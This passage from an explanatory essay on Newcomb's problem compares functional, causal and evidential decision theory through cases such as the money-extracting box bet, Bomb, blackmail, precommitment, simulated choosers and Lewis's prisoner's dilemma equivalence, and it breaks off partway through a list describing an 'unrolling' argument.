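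Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, sees a deeper problem with the words "depends on". If they refer to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If they refer to what the agent can affect, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her winnings also depend on the contents of a box she cannot affect. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. People who disagree about dependence will therefore also disagree about which problems are fair, so appealing to fairness cannot settle their dispute.

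### The same boxes or the same predictor?

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Their predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica's opaque box is therefore full in 90% of rounds and Chloe's in 10%. The table gives the average winnings from each choice in both sets of rounds:

| Rounds | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
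|---|---|---|
| Erica's (box full 90% of the time) | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Chloe's (box full 10% of the time) | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares people who face the same predictor. She contrasts her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares people who face the same box contents, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more.

Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Fred saw $1,000,000 in one box and took only that box, while Erica saw that hers was empty. Fred won more, yet Erica agrees that he was wrong to leave the $1,000. Erica replies that she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe had the same evidence. Her position is consistent, but it allows winnings to be compared only between people who know the same things, and Chloe can ask why a fair comparison requires the same knowledge but not the same box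 contents.

Chloe's measure also has a problem, because holding the contents fixed can make each option look worse than the other. In another game, the predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time. A player who picks the black door averages $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 in the same rounds. If she picks the white door, she averages $20 and the black door would have averaged $80. Chloe eventually proposes that rational people are those who create the most wealth in the long run, who need not be those who end up with the most.

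### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene treats the dispute as a choice between two experimental designs, both of which measure ordinary causal effects. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the prediction, two-boxers earn $1,000 more. If she instead varies the decision theory that people follow, starting before the prediction, people whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more.

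Greene prefers to test decision theories by how well their followers do. When two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if the more rational one did worse. This "success-first" approach does not fully support EDT, because EDT's followers tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent. It also recommends smoking in the lesion case, because adopting a different theory would not remove the lesion. But the approach does not settle the case where the prediction was made before the agent was born, since no theory she adopts could affect it. Greene thinks an experiment on that case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality.

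Sjölander turns a similar idea into a formula. He imagines a policy-maker who could use education or regulation to make everyone in a population follow one decision theory, and he scores each theory by the average welfare that would result. In Newcomb's problem the score of a theory d is

$1,000 × P(two-boxing under d) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(predicted two-boxing under d)).

Let c be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. CDT then scores $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c), and EDT scores $1,000,000 × (1 − e). CDT is better if

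c − e < 0.001.

His verdict therefore depends on how the predictor works. If it uses only age, sex and education, changing theory does not change the prediction, and followers of CDT win $1,000 more than followers of EDT. If it uses body language or neural activity that varies with the theory a person follows, c − e could be close to 1, in which case followers of EDT win nearly $999,000 more. A good record with today's population does not show which kind of predictor it is, because one that relies on education may be very accurate now and fail completely once everyone has learned a new theory.

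The threshold of 0.001 is the same as FDT's, but Sjölander's difference is purely causal because the policy-maker acts before the prediction. A causal decision theorist acting as policy-maker would also teach one-boxing if the effect were large enough, but would still think that a graduate of the programme should take both boxes.

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the best procedure for an agent to follow may not be the correct standard for judging her acts. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb than if she thinks only about checkmate. The best procedure also depends on the world. In a society that burned followers of FDT at the stake, an agent would do better to follow almost any other theory. Abram Demski replies that CDT and EDT would often recommend adopting FDT for later problems,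 while FDT would recommend keeping itself. This is awkward for CDT and EDT, but it is a contradiction only if the best procedure must always pick the best act, which MacAskill denies.

### A bet that CDT accepts

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that she did as well as her situation allowed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which she could have kept all her money by buying nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that the seller's predictions are 75% accurate.

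Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT and FDT recommend buying nothing.

A causal decision theorist instead holds the prediction fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would take the first or the second box, and p₀ her probability that the seller predicted she would take neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. She calculates an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

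Oesterheld and Conitzer then change the example so that the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing it only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday she would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays, although she could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

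The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. With an accuracy of 55%, she could put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. At least one box would still look worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, but the box the buyer took would contain about $0.95 on average. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller could not foresee the result, but CDT never strictly prefers to toss it. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss a coin.

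Another reply to the Monday offer is that CDT's advice also changes in Newcomb's problem once the prediction has been made, and most decision theorists do not count that against it, because the agent can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. In any case, the reply does not apply to the original bet, which involves only one decision.

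Causal decision theorists could also modify their theory, for example by permitting only "ratifiable" choices, which still look best once the agent knows she will make them. This doesn't help here, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If she knows she will take one box, the other looks better, and if she knows she will take neither, both look good.

A more promising amendment has the buyer consider several sets of probabilities at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. She judges each option by the set least favourable to it, so she buys nothing. She still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the bet a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and they may be right, but this amendment lets her turn down the bet without becoming a one-boxer.

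### When EDT ends up poorer

Wells answers the taunt with a case in which the opportunities are equal. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. Before she chooses, she sees a light, unless she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it. A predictor has already set the light. It turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicted she would take the box for free, and off if the box holds the bill and it predicted she would pay for the box. Otherwise it tossed a coin to set the light.

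Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. Paying for the box is then conclusive evidence of the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. An evidential decision theorist who looks will therefore pay in either case and lose $2,000 on average. Because she foresees this, she pays the fee instead of looking, takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

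Ahmed objects that the two agents start in different positions, because they expect to make different choices later. Weatherson replies that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one.

Weatherson adds a game without that complication. The agent sees how a coin has landed and says "up" or "down" to a demon, who has predicted her strategy and must guess the result. EDT recommends "up" on heads and "down" on tails. The demon can then work out how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42 units. A version of CDT proposed by Gallow recommends "up" every time, so the demon learns nothing about the coin, and the agent averages 127. Much of that comes from a prize of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails. If the prize were below 60, EDT's followers would average more. But the two theories disagree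 only about what to say on tails, when this prize can't be won. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot consistently appeal to winnings. The argument does not affect theories like FDT, which take into account how a choice in one situation affects the agent's prospects in others.

### Bomb and blackmail

MacAskill offers the Bomb case as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it forecast that she would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it had forecast that she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

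CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if the agent's decision procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, that an agent who is certain what each act would bring about should choose the act with the best outcome.

Defenders of FDT judge her policy over all its branches. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. A policy of going left costs her D divided by a trillion trillion on average, while going right costs $100, so going left is better if D is less than 100 trillion trillion. Demski compares someone who objects to the bomb with a gambler who takes a bet at these odds, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet. But unlike the gambler, who can do nothing once the dice have fallen, the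 agent can still pay $100 and live.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the probabilities an agent had before she learned anything. If she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, she should choose hummus. Demski replies that her policy could already have been to choose whichever she turns out to like. Following that policy leads to the same sandwich as using what she has learned, whereas in Bomb the two approaches lead to different boxes.

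One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the Bomb case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, going left was the obvious choice, and an updateless agent can follow the policy "left if there is no bomb, right if there is". Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case, the real agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. But if she cares only about herself, this is no reason to go left, because a simulation has nothing to gain from either choice and a real person who went left would burn.

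Schwarz gives a less exotic example. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because she has already received the demand and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

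FDT's advice here depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly targets people who would refuse to pay. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure costs the victim $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. Above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. If ruin in Schwarz's case is also equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Few real blackmailers are that accurate, but Schwarz can stipulate that his is.

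Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT may do better over their lifetimes, because they receive fewer blackmail demands. But among people who are being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do far better. He prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits he cannot prove this is the right test. Defenders of FDT also count the people who were never blackmailed because they would have refused. Schwarz leaves them out because an agent who is being blackmailed already knows that she is not one of them.

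An evidential decision theorist can avoid this objection. She can one-box when the box is opaque, pay Schwarz's blackmailer and leave the bomb alone. The objection applies to her only if she defends one-boxing by averaging over situations she would rule out if she could see inside the box, because by the same reasoning she should take the bomb.

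## Can a causal decision theorist take one box?

A causal decision theorist has a reason to one-box if she can do something that causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. She might do this by committing to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. Or she might be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast, in which case her choice determines whether the real box is full. Both arguments use only ordinary causation. It is harder to show that either applies to a flesh-and-blood person who reaches the boxes without a prior commitment.

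### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose the chooser hears about the game the day before the examination and can hire a guard who will let her take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000 with the guard. Without him, she knows she will take both boxes, so she can expect $11,000. CDT therefore recommends hiring the guard, even for several hundred thousand dollars.

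The philosopher Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages on this basis. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered all its information. The chooser can still influence the prediction during this stage, so she should commit to one-boxing. Burgess agrees with other causal decision theorists that anyone who has reached the second stage should take both boxes. He thinks this advice matters little in practice, because by then only the $1,000 is at stake, and people who arrive uncommitted should have prepared earlier. He does not suggest committing to one box and then switching, which a good predictor would foresee.

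The first stage may be over before the chooser can do anything. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the predictor relies on her DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing at every later point in her life. Hiring a guard at twenty, for example, cannot change the DNA she was born with.

Having reason to bind oneself to an act does not imply having reason to perform it when one is not bound. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) illustrates this with the transparent version of the problem. Followers of CDT and EDT would both accept a binding commitment to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. The paper then describes an agent who has made no commitment, sees the million, wishes she had made one, and leaves the $1,000 anyway. CDT supports the commitment but not her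 later choice, because leaving the money cannot cause her to have committed herself earlier. Similarly, someone whose uninsured house has burned down may wish she had paid a premium last year, but she has no reason to pay it now.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent who can one-box without a binding commitment should do so, but their argument relies on subjunctive dependence, not on the causal benefits of commitment.

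### Keeping to a plan

Some philosophers argue that a rational person can bind herself just by making a plan, without an external restraint such as a guard. The usual test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) discusses alongside Newcomb's problem. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward depends only on the scan, so by noon she will have no reason to drink. If she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

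David Gauthier argued that a rational agent carries out a plan as long as she expects to do better by continuing with it than she would have done without it. The woman in the toxin case prefers $10,000 and an unpleasant afternoon to neither, so she should drink the toxin. Since she knows this the night before, she can form the intention to drink it. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then treats that choice as a reason to carry it out, even when another act would otherwise look better. On either view, someone who planned to one-box before the examination should take one box afterwards.

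A causal decision theorist can object that Gauthier compares the wrong options. At noon the woman is choosing between drinking and not drinking, not between drinking and never having made the plan, and she will have the same amount of money whether or not she drinks. On this view, she cannot win the $10,000 by honest means, even if she regrets that.

Neither account helps a person who first hears of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, since she had no plan to keep. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory does cover her, because it requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do earlier, whether or not she had the chance. The theory is close to updateless decision theory and likewise requires Parfit's hitchhiker to pay. But it depends on the principle that one should act as if bound, which CDT does not support.

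### Is the decision itself the common cause?

Spohn thinks a causal decision theorist can one-box without adding such a principle. He had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976 but came to feel that something was wrong with a theory of rationality whose followers complain that irrationality is rewarded.

Spohn distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. The act is picking up one box or two, and the decision is an earlier state of mind in which the chooser's beliefs and desires have produced an intention. In Eells's version of the tickle defence, which leads to two-boxing, some other factor causes both the decision and the prediction. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction. A decision to one-box leads the chooser to pick up one box and the predictor to fill it. If this is right, deciding to one-box has better effects than deciding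 to two-box, so CDT recommends it.

When Spohn removes the decision from his causal diagram, the resulting diagram has an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow". It represents the fact that one decision caused both the act and the prediction, not backward causation.

Spohn illustrates the distinction with two versions of the smoking case. In one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second version. Unlike a follower of EDT, he therefore does not have to accept every correlation as a reason for acting.

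Spohn's account fits the toxin puzzle well. The scientist asks for a decision by midnight, and for Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. The woman decides in the evening to drink, earns the money, and drinks at noon without thinking about it again. If she has not decided by midnight, Spohn agrees that the only rational decision is not to drink.

Newcomb's problem has no such deadline, and the chooser may start deliberating only when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, just as people who have never wondered whether polar bears live in Africa have long had a settled view on it. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

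Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. If the chooser can still do this after the prediction is made, her final decision comes too late to have caused the prediction. If she cannot, she is only discovering a decision she has already made when she deliberates. Spohn's diagram may describe a committed one-boxer correctly, but someone who finds no such commitment in herself cannot use it to decide what to do.

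Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend a related view that the predictor's examination and the agent's choice are parts of one process. They compare it to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, but a golfer who therefore plans to skip the follow-through will hit the ball badly. Similarly, they argue, a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, so what the predictor finds in her and what she later chooses are not independent. The only reliable way to get the million is to be disposed to one-box and then do so.

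The comparison works because a golfer cannot separate the two halves of her swing. If she could decide whether to stop after the ball was in the air, stopping would save her sore shoulder without spoiling the shot. The chooser in Newcomb's problem has ample time to make such a separate decision. Viger and colleagues would answer that, given the predictor's reliable success, if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty. This answer allows the past to vary with the act, which standard CDT forbids. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also goes beyond a purely causal model to reach one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge.

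### Functional decision theory as a theory of commitment

A 2026 proposal reinterprets FDT as a theory of how people should commit their later selves, sometimes to choices that are irrational by the time they make them. The agent resolves now that, in any later problem, she will do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to doing. Decision theory, which would be separate, would still determine which choices are rational. An agent who took the bomb in MacAskill's example would then be keeping an earlier resolution, and her choice would not have to be rational in itself.

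This might settle part of the dispute, because a causal decision theorist can see a reason to make such a resolution. Making one also requires no unusual psychological powers, since a person who tells herself at night to get up early is more likely to do it. Whether anyone could keep a resolution that would kill her is an empirical question, as acknowledged in the proposal.

But a causal decision theorist has reason to make the resolution only for its effects, and the resolution cannot affect a predictor who has already gathered information about her. The proposal's answer is that before people make the resolution, nobody has modelled them in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true in ordinary life, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor may have examined the chooser before she had heard of the problem or the resolution. If she one-boxes anyway, she is once again acting as if the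 resolution had bound her when the predictor examined her, although it had not.

The proposal also does not resolve FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles. An agent playing against someone who only resembles her has to know how that person's choice would vary with her own before she can say which commitment would be good.

### Predictors that use statistics

Neal thinks CDT gives the right answer against every possible predictor, and that the right answer depends on how the predictor works. He begins with predictors that someone could build today.

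Such a predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education, height or brain volume, and predicts from how often people in each category have one-boxed. To collect these frequencies, it first has to deceive people. It tells a sample of them that they face a real Newcomb problem and a predictor of some stated accuracy, and records what they do. If it could not achieve that accuracy using the results, it states a lower figure to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it states.

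In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller group and does so at random 13.9% of the time for the larger group. It is right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. A chooser who does not know her category can treat her choice as evidence of the forecast, so EDT values one-boxing at about $770,000 and two-boxing at about $231,000.

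Separating the groups shows why Neal recommends two-boxing:

| Category | Chance that the box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Within each group, the box is equally likely to be full for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average because 73% of them come from the smaller group, compared with about 11% of two-boxers. Taking one box does not move anyone into the smaller group.

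Neal has some evidence that people are predictable enough for this. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes Newcomb problem and falsely told them that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. Sixty-five percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices with about 70% accuracy. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

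Neal's argument also requires that the chooser regard herself as typical and that, unlike the philosophy student facing the oracle, she not know how the predictor treats people in her category. He thinks a predictor could prevent her from knowing by keeping its categories secret or using obscure ones. Real people know a great deal about themselves, so he does not claim that this would always work, only that one can easily imagine it working without fantastic technology.

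Neal argues that if the chooser would take both boxes whatever she learned about the causes of her choice, she should take both without learning anything. Ahmed rejects this step. He thinks she faces two different problems, because her act is a sign of what is in the opaque box before she learns the causes, but not afterwards. Neal's examples make the causal case for taking both boxes more vivid, but they will not by themselves convince someone who thinks that such signs are reasons to act.

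### The impersonal problem

To strengthen the causal intuition, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. It fills every opaque box if it predicts that most people would one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty.

Suppose the chooser knows that either 80% or 20% of people in her city would one-box, and considers both equally likely. She also thinks of herself as typical. If she one-boxes, the probability that she lives in a one-boxing city is

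(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

According to EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But in either kind of city, everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers go home with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice here by arguing that two-boxers end up poorer.

She could ask two-boxers in other cities. If half the cities are of each kind, one-boxers across all of them average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal considers the same comparison for groups of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, and replies that a player cannot control which group she belongs to. Causal decision theorists give the same reply to the original problem. It is more persuasive in the impersonal version, because it is hard to believe that one person's choice has any bearing on how a whole city thinks.

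Neal regards voting as a case of this kind, and gives an example in which EDT's recommendation looks strange. A conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. EDT recommends that she stay at home, because voting would be evidence that more of her opponents were voting. CDT probably also recommends staying at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to change the result.

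### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal argues that statistics cannot produce near-perfect forecasts, because some people's choices depend on details such as whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To be 99.99% accurate, the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a sufficiently good one is possible.

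Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the chooser would then be a conscious person with thoughts like hers. While she deliberates, she cannot tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an equal chance of each, the expected benefit of one-boxing over two-boxing is

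0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. A simulated chooser makes her choice before the predictor fills the box, so the argument does not require her choice to affect the past.

The calculation assumes that the simulated chooser values the real person's money as much as her own. Let s be the chance that she is simulated, and w the value she would then place on each dollar that goes to the real person, compared with a dollar of her own. One-boxing is better when

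s × w × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000.

The table gives the expected benefit of one-boxing over two-boxing for several values:

| Chance of being simulated | Values the real person's money fully (w = 1) | Values it at 1% (w = 0.01) | Does not value it (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 | $4,500 | −$500 |
| 1/3 | $332,667 | $2,667 | −$667 |
| 1/4 | $249,250 | $1,750 | −$750 |

CDT recommends one-boxing if the chooser, who may be a simulation, has a little concern for the real person. If she has none, it recommends two-boxing again. Neal thinks complete indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated and real choosers have almost identical thoughts and the simulated one is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent, since a person who cared only about "me" at this moment would not care about her future self either. But people may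 care about their future selves because those selves will continue their lives, and the real chooser does not continue the life of a simulation that the predictor has switched off. In Neal's statement of the problem, the chooser cares only about the money she obtains. For the argument to work, if she is a simulation, that must include money the real person obtains.

The smaller chances in the table come from an example by Cooper and colleagues, in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the chooser and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. If she thinks that heads and tails remain equally likely, and that on tails she is equally likely to be the original chooser or the simulation, the chance that she is simulated is 1/4. If she instead gives equal weight to all three possible choosers, one on heads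 and two on tails, the chance is 1/3. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but the choice between one box and two does not depend on it.

Cooper and colleagues show that this approach extends to a wide range of predictors. For these, an agent can assign herself chances of being simulated such that CDT permits the policy she would have chosen in advance. The main requirement is that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with her probability of choosing each act. If it jumps, no reasonable assignment works in some cases. Even where the result holds, CDT may also permit other policies, so it does not guarantee that she will follow the best one.

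The real and simulated choosers don't have to be treated as one person making one choice. Neal describes a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best strategy is for each chooser to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. The real chooser then occasionally collects the extra $1,000, while two simulations are very unlikely to two-box together and leave the opaque box empty. This gains only eight cents on average over always one-boxing, but it shows that a chooser can benefit when her copies don't all act alike.

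### Does the predictor need a conscious simulation?

An accurate simulation might not be conscious. If the chooser knows that she is conscious and that the simulation is not, she knows that she is the real chooser. Her choice therefore cannot cause the box to be filled, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal accepts this, and thinks she should treat such a predictor as she would one that uses statistics.

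A predictor might also be accurate without simulating anyone in detail. If 98% of people had firm views about the boxes, and the predictor could identify those views from an interview, it could guess at random about the other 2% and still be right 99% of the time. Neal can reply that a person who knows her view is firm also knows what the predictor has forecast, which violates one of his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. This reply does not cover people who don't know that their views are firm.

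Neal uses his division of predictors to argue that FDT is unnecessary. If the predictor uses categories, he thinks FDT may well recommend two-boxing, because nothing models the chooser's reasoning. FDT's followers would then be poorer than one-boxers, just as CDT's are. FDT could recommend one-boxing only if the chooser supposed that the people who supplied the statistics had also chosen differently, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". If the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the chooser, CDT already recommends one-boxing.

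He admits that some predictors may fall in between, modeling the chooser too closely to count as statistical but not closely enough to create a conscious person. In these cases FDT still recommends one-boxing, because it does not require the model to be conscious, while CDT recommends two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that a causal decision theorist might one-box here as well, if she thinks that she could be the prediction in the predictor's mind. They argue that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction matches her choice. But this requires her to take seriously that she might be a calculation with no experiences. If she is certain that she is having experiences, she can rule that out, and then her choice matches the prediction but does not cause it.

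## What happens when Newcomb's problem is rewritten as a repeated game?

Suppose a chooser faces Newcomb's boxes every day, and the predictor fills each opaque box according to what she did the day before. She then has an ordinary causal reason to one-box, because taking the extra $1,000 today leaves tomorrow's opaque box empty. An argument that appeared online in 2022 uses this to defend one-boxing in the original problem without any acausal step. The argument turns Newcomb's problem into a series of prisoner's dilemmas, so it depends on how closely the two problems match.

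### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner sits alone with a transparent box holding $1,000, which she may take or leave. If she leaves it, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. The payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

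From one prisoner's side, the problem comes down to three facts:

1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two. In place of the third, the chooser receives the $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor forecasts that she will leave the $1,000. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The forecast does not have to come first, so long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, so long as the $1,000,000 depends on the outcome of some process that could be used to make one. The clearest example is simulation. Someone could build a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of her predicament and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern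 of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

A fellow prisoner may be a poor replica, but Lewis shows that a poor one is enough. Take the agent's probability that the other prisoner will match her if she takes the money, and her probability that he will match her if she leaves it. EDT recommends leaving the money when the average of the two is greater than

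(1 + k) / 2,

where k is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Here k is 0.001, so the average must exceed 0.5005, the same accuracy that EDT requires of Newcomb's predictor. The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose she thinks the other prisoner will leave his money with probability 0.9 if she leaves hers and 0.8 if she takes hers. The probabilities of a match are then 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. EDT values leaving the money at $900,000 and taking it at $801,000.

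Lewis would take the money in both problems, however alike the prisoners were. He equated the problems to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything about rationality. Prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so if the two problems are the same, Newcomb's problem is common too. But the equivalence does not favour either answer, since someone who is sure she should cooperate with a like-minded partner can use it to argue for one-boxing.

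### Sobel's and Bermúdez's objections

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel accepted the equivalence only for some cases. Two prisoners can be almost certain to choose alike without either choice being evidence of the other. Suppose a prisoner is 98% sure that she will leave her money and, on separate grounds, 98% sure that the other prisoner will leave his. The probability that they match is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%. But she thinks he is just as likely to leave his money if she takes hers, so EDT recommends taking it, as CDT does.

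Lewis's threshold already covers this case. The probabilities of a match are 0.98 if she leaves the money and 0.02 if she takes it, so the average is only 0.5. Lewis accepts that nobody would then have a reason to leave the money, but thinks the case could still legitimately be called a version of Newcomb's problem, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the name.

José Luis Bermúdez objected more strongly. He argued that a player in a prisoner's dilemma must take all four outcomes seriously. If she is confident that the other player is her replica, she will dismiss the two outcomes in which they choose differently, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis and calls this argument unsound. The low threshold gives one reason to agree. A player who thinks there is a 60% chance of a match already faces a conflict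 between EDT and CDT, but she still gives a 40% probability to the outcomes that Bermúdez says she must dismiss, so his objection applies only to nearly perfect replicas.

Bermúdez later added that the predictor is not a player, because it has no preferences among the outcomes. This only slightly weakens Lewis's argument, because Lewis compares the chooser with one prisoner and uses a second Newcomb problem to describe the other. It is a stronger objection to treating the predictor itself as the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma.

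### The unrolling argument

The 2022 argument does treat the predictor that way. It starts from the thought that Newcomb's problem contains a loop, in which the choice determines the forecast and the forecast determines what the choice is between. Unrolling spreads this loop out over time:

1. The predictor uses only past choices. It no longer examines the player's present reasoning.
2. For the forecasts to stay accurate, the past must also determine the present choice. The player therefore picks a simple program at the start, and the program makes the same choice in every round.
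3. The program's last choice is now a perfect guide to its next one. The predictor can simply respond to the previous round, so the problem becomes a repeated game.
4. In each round, the player's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, with one-boxing as her way of cooperating and filling the box as the predictor's.
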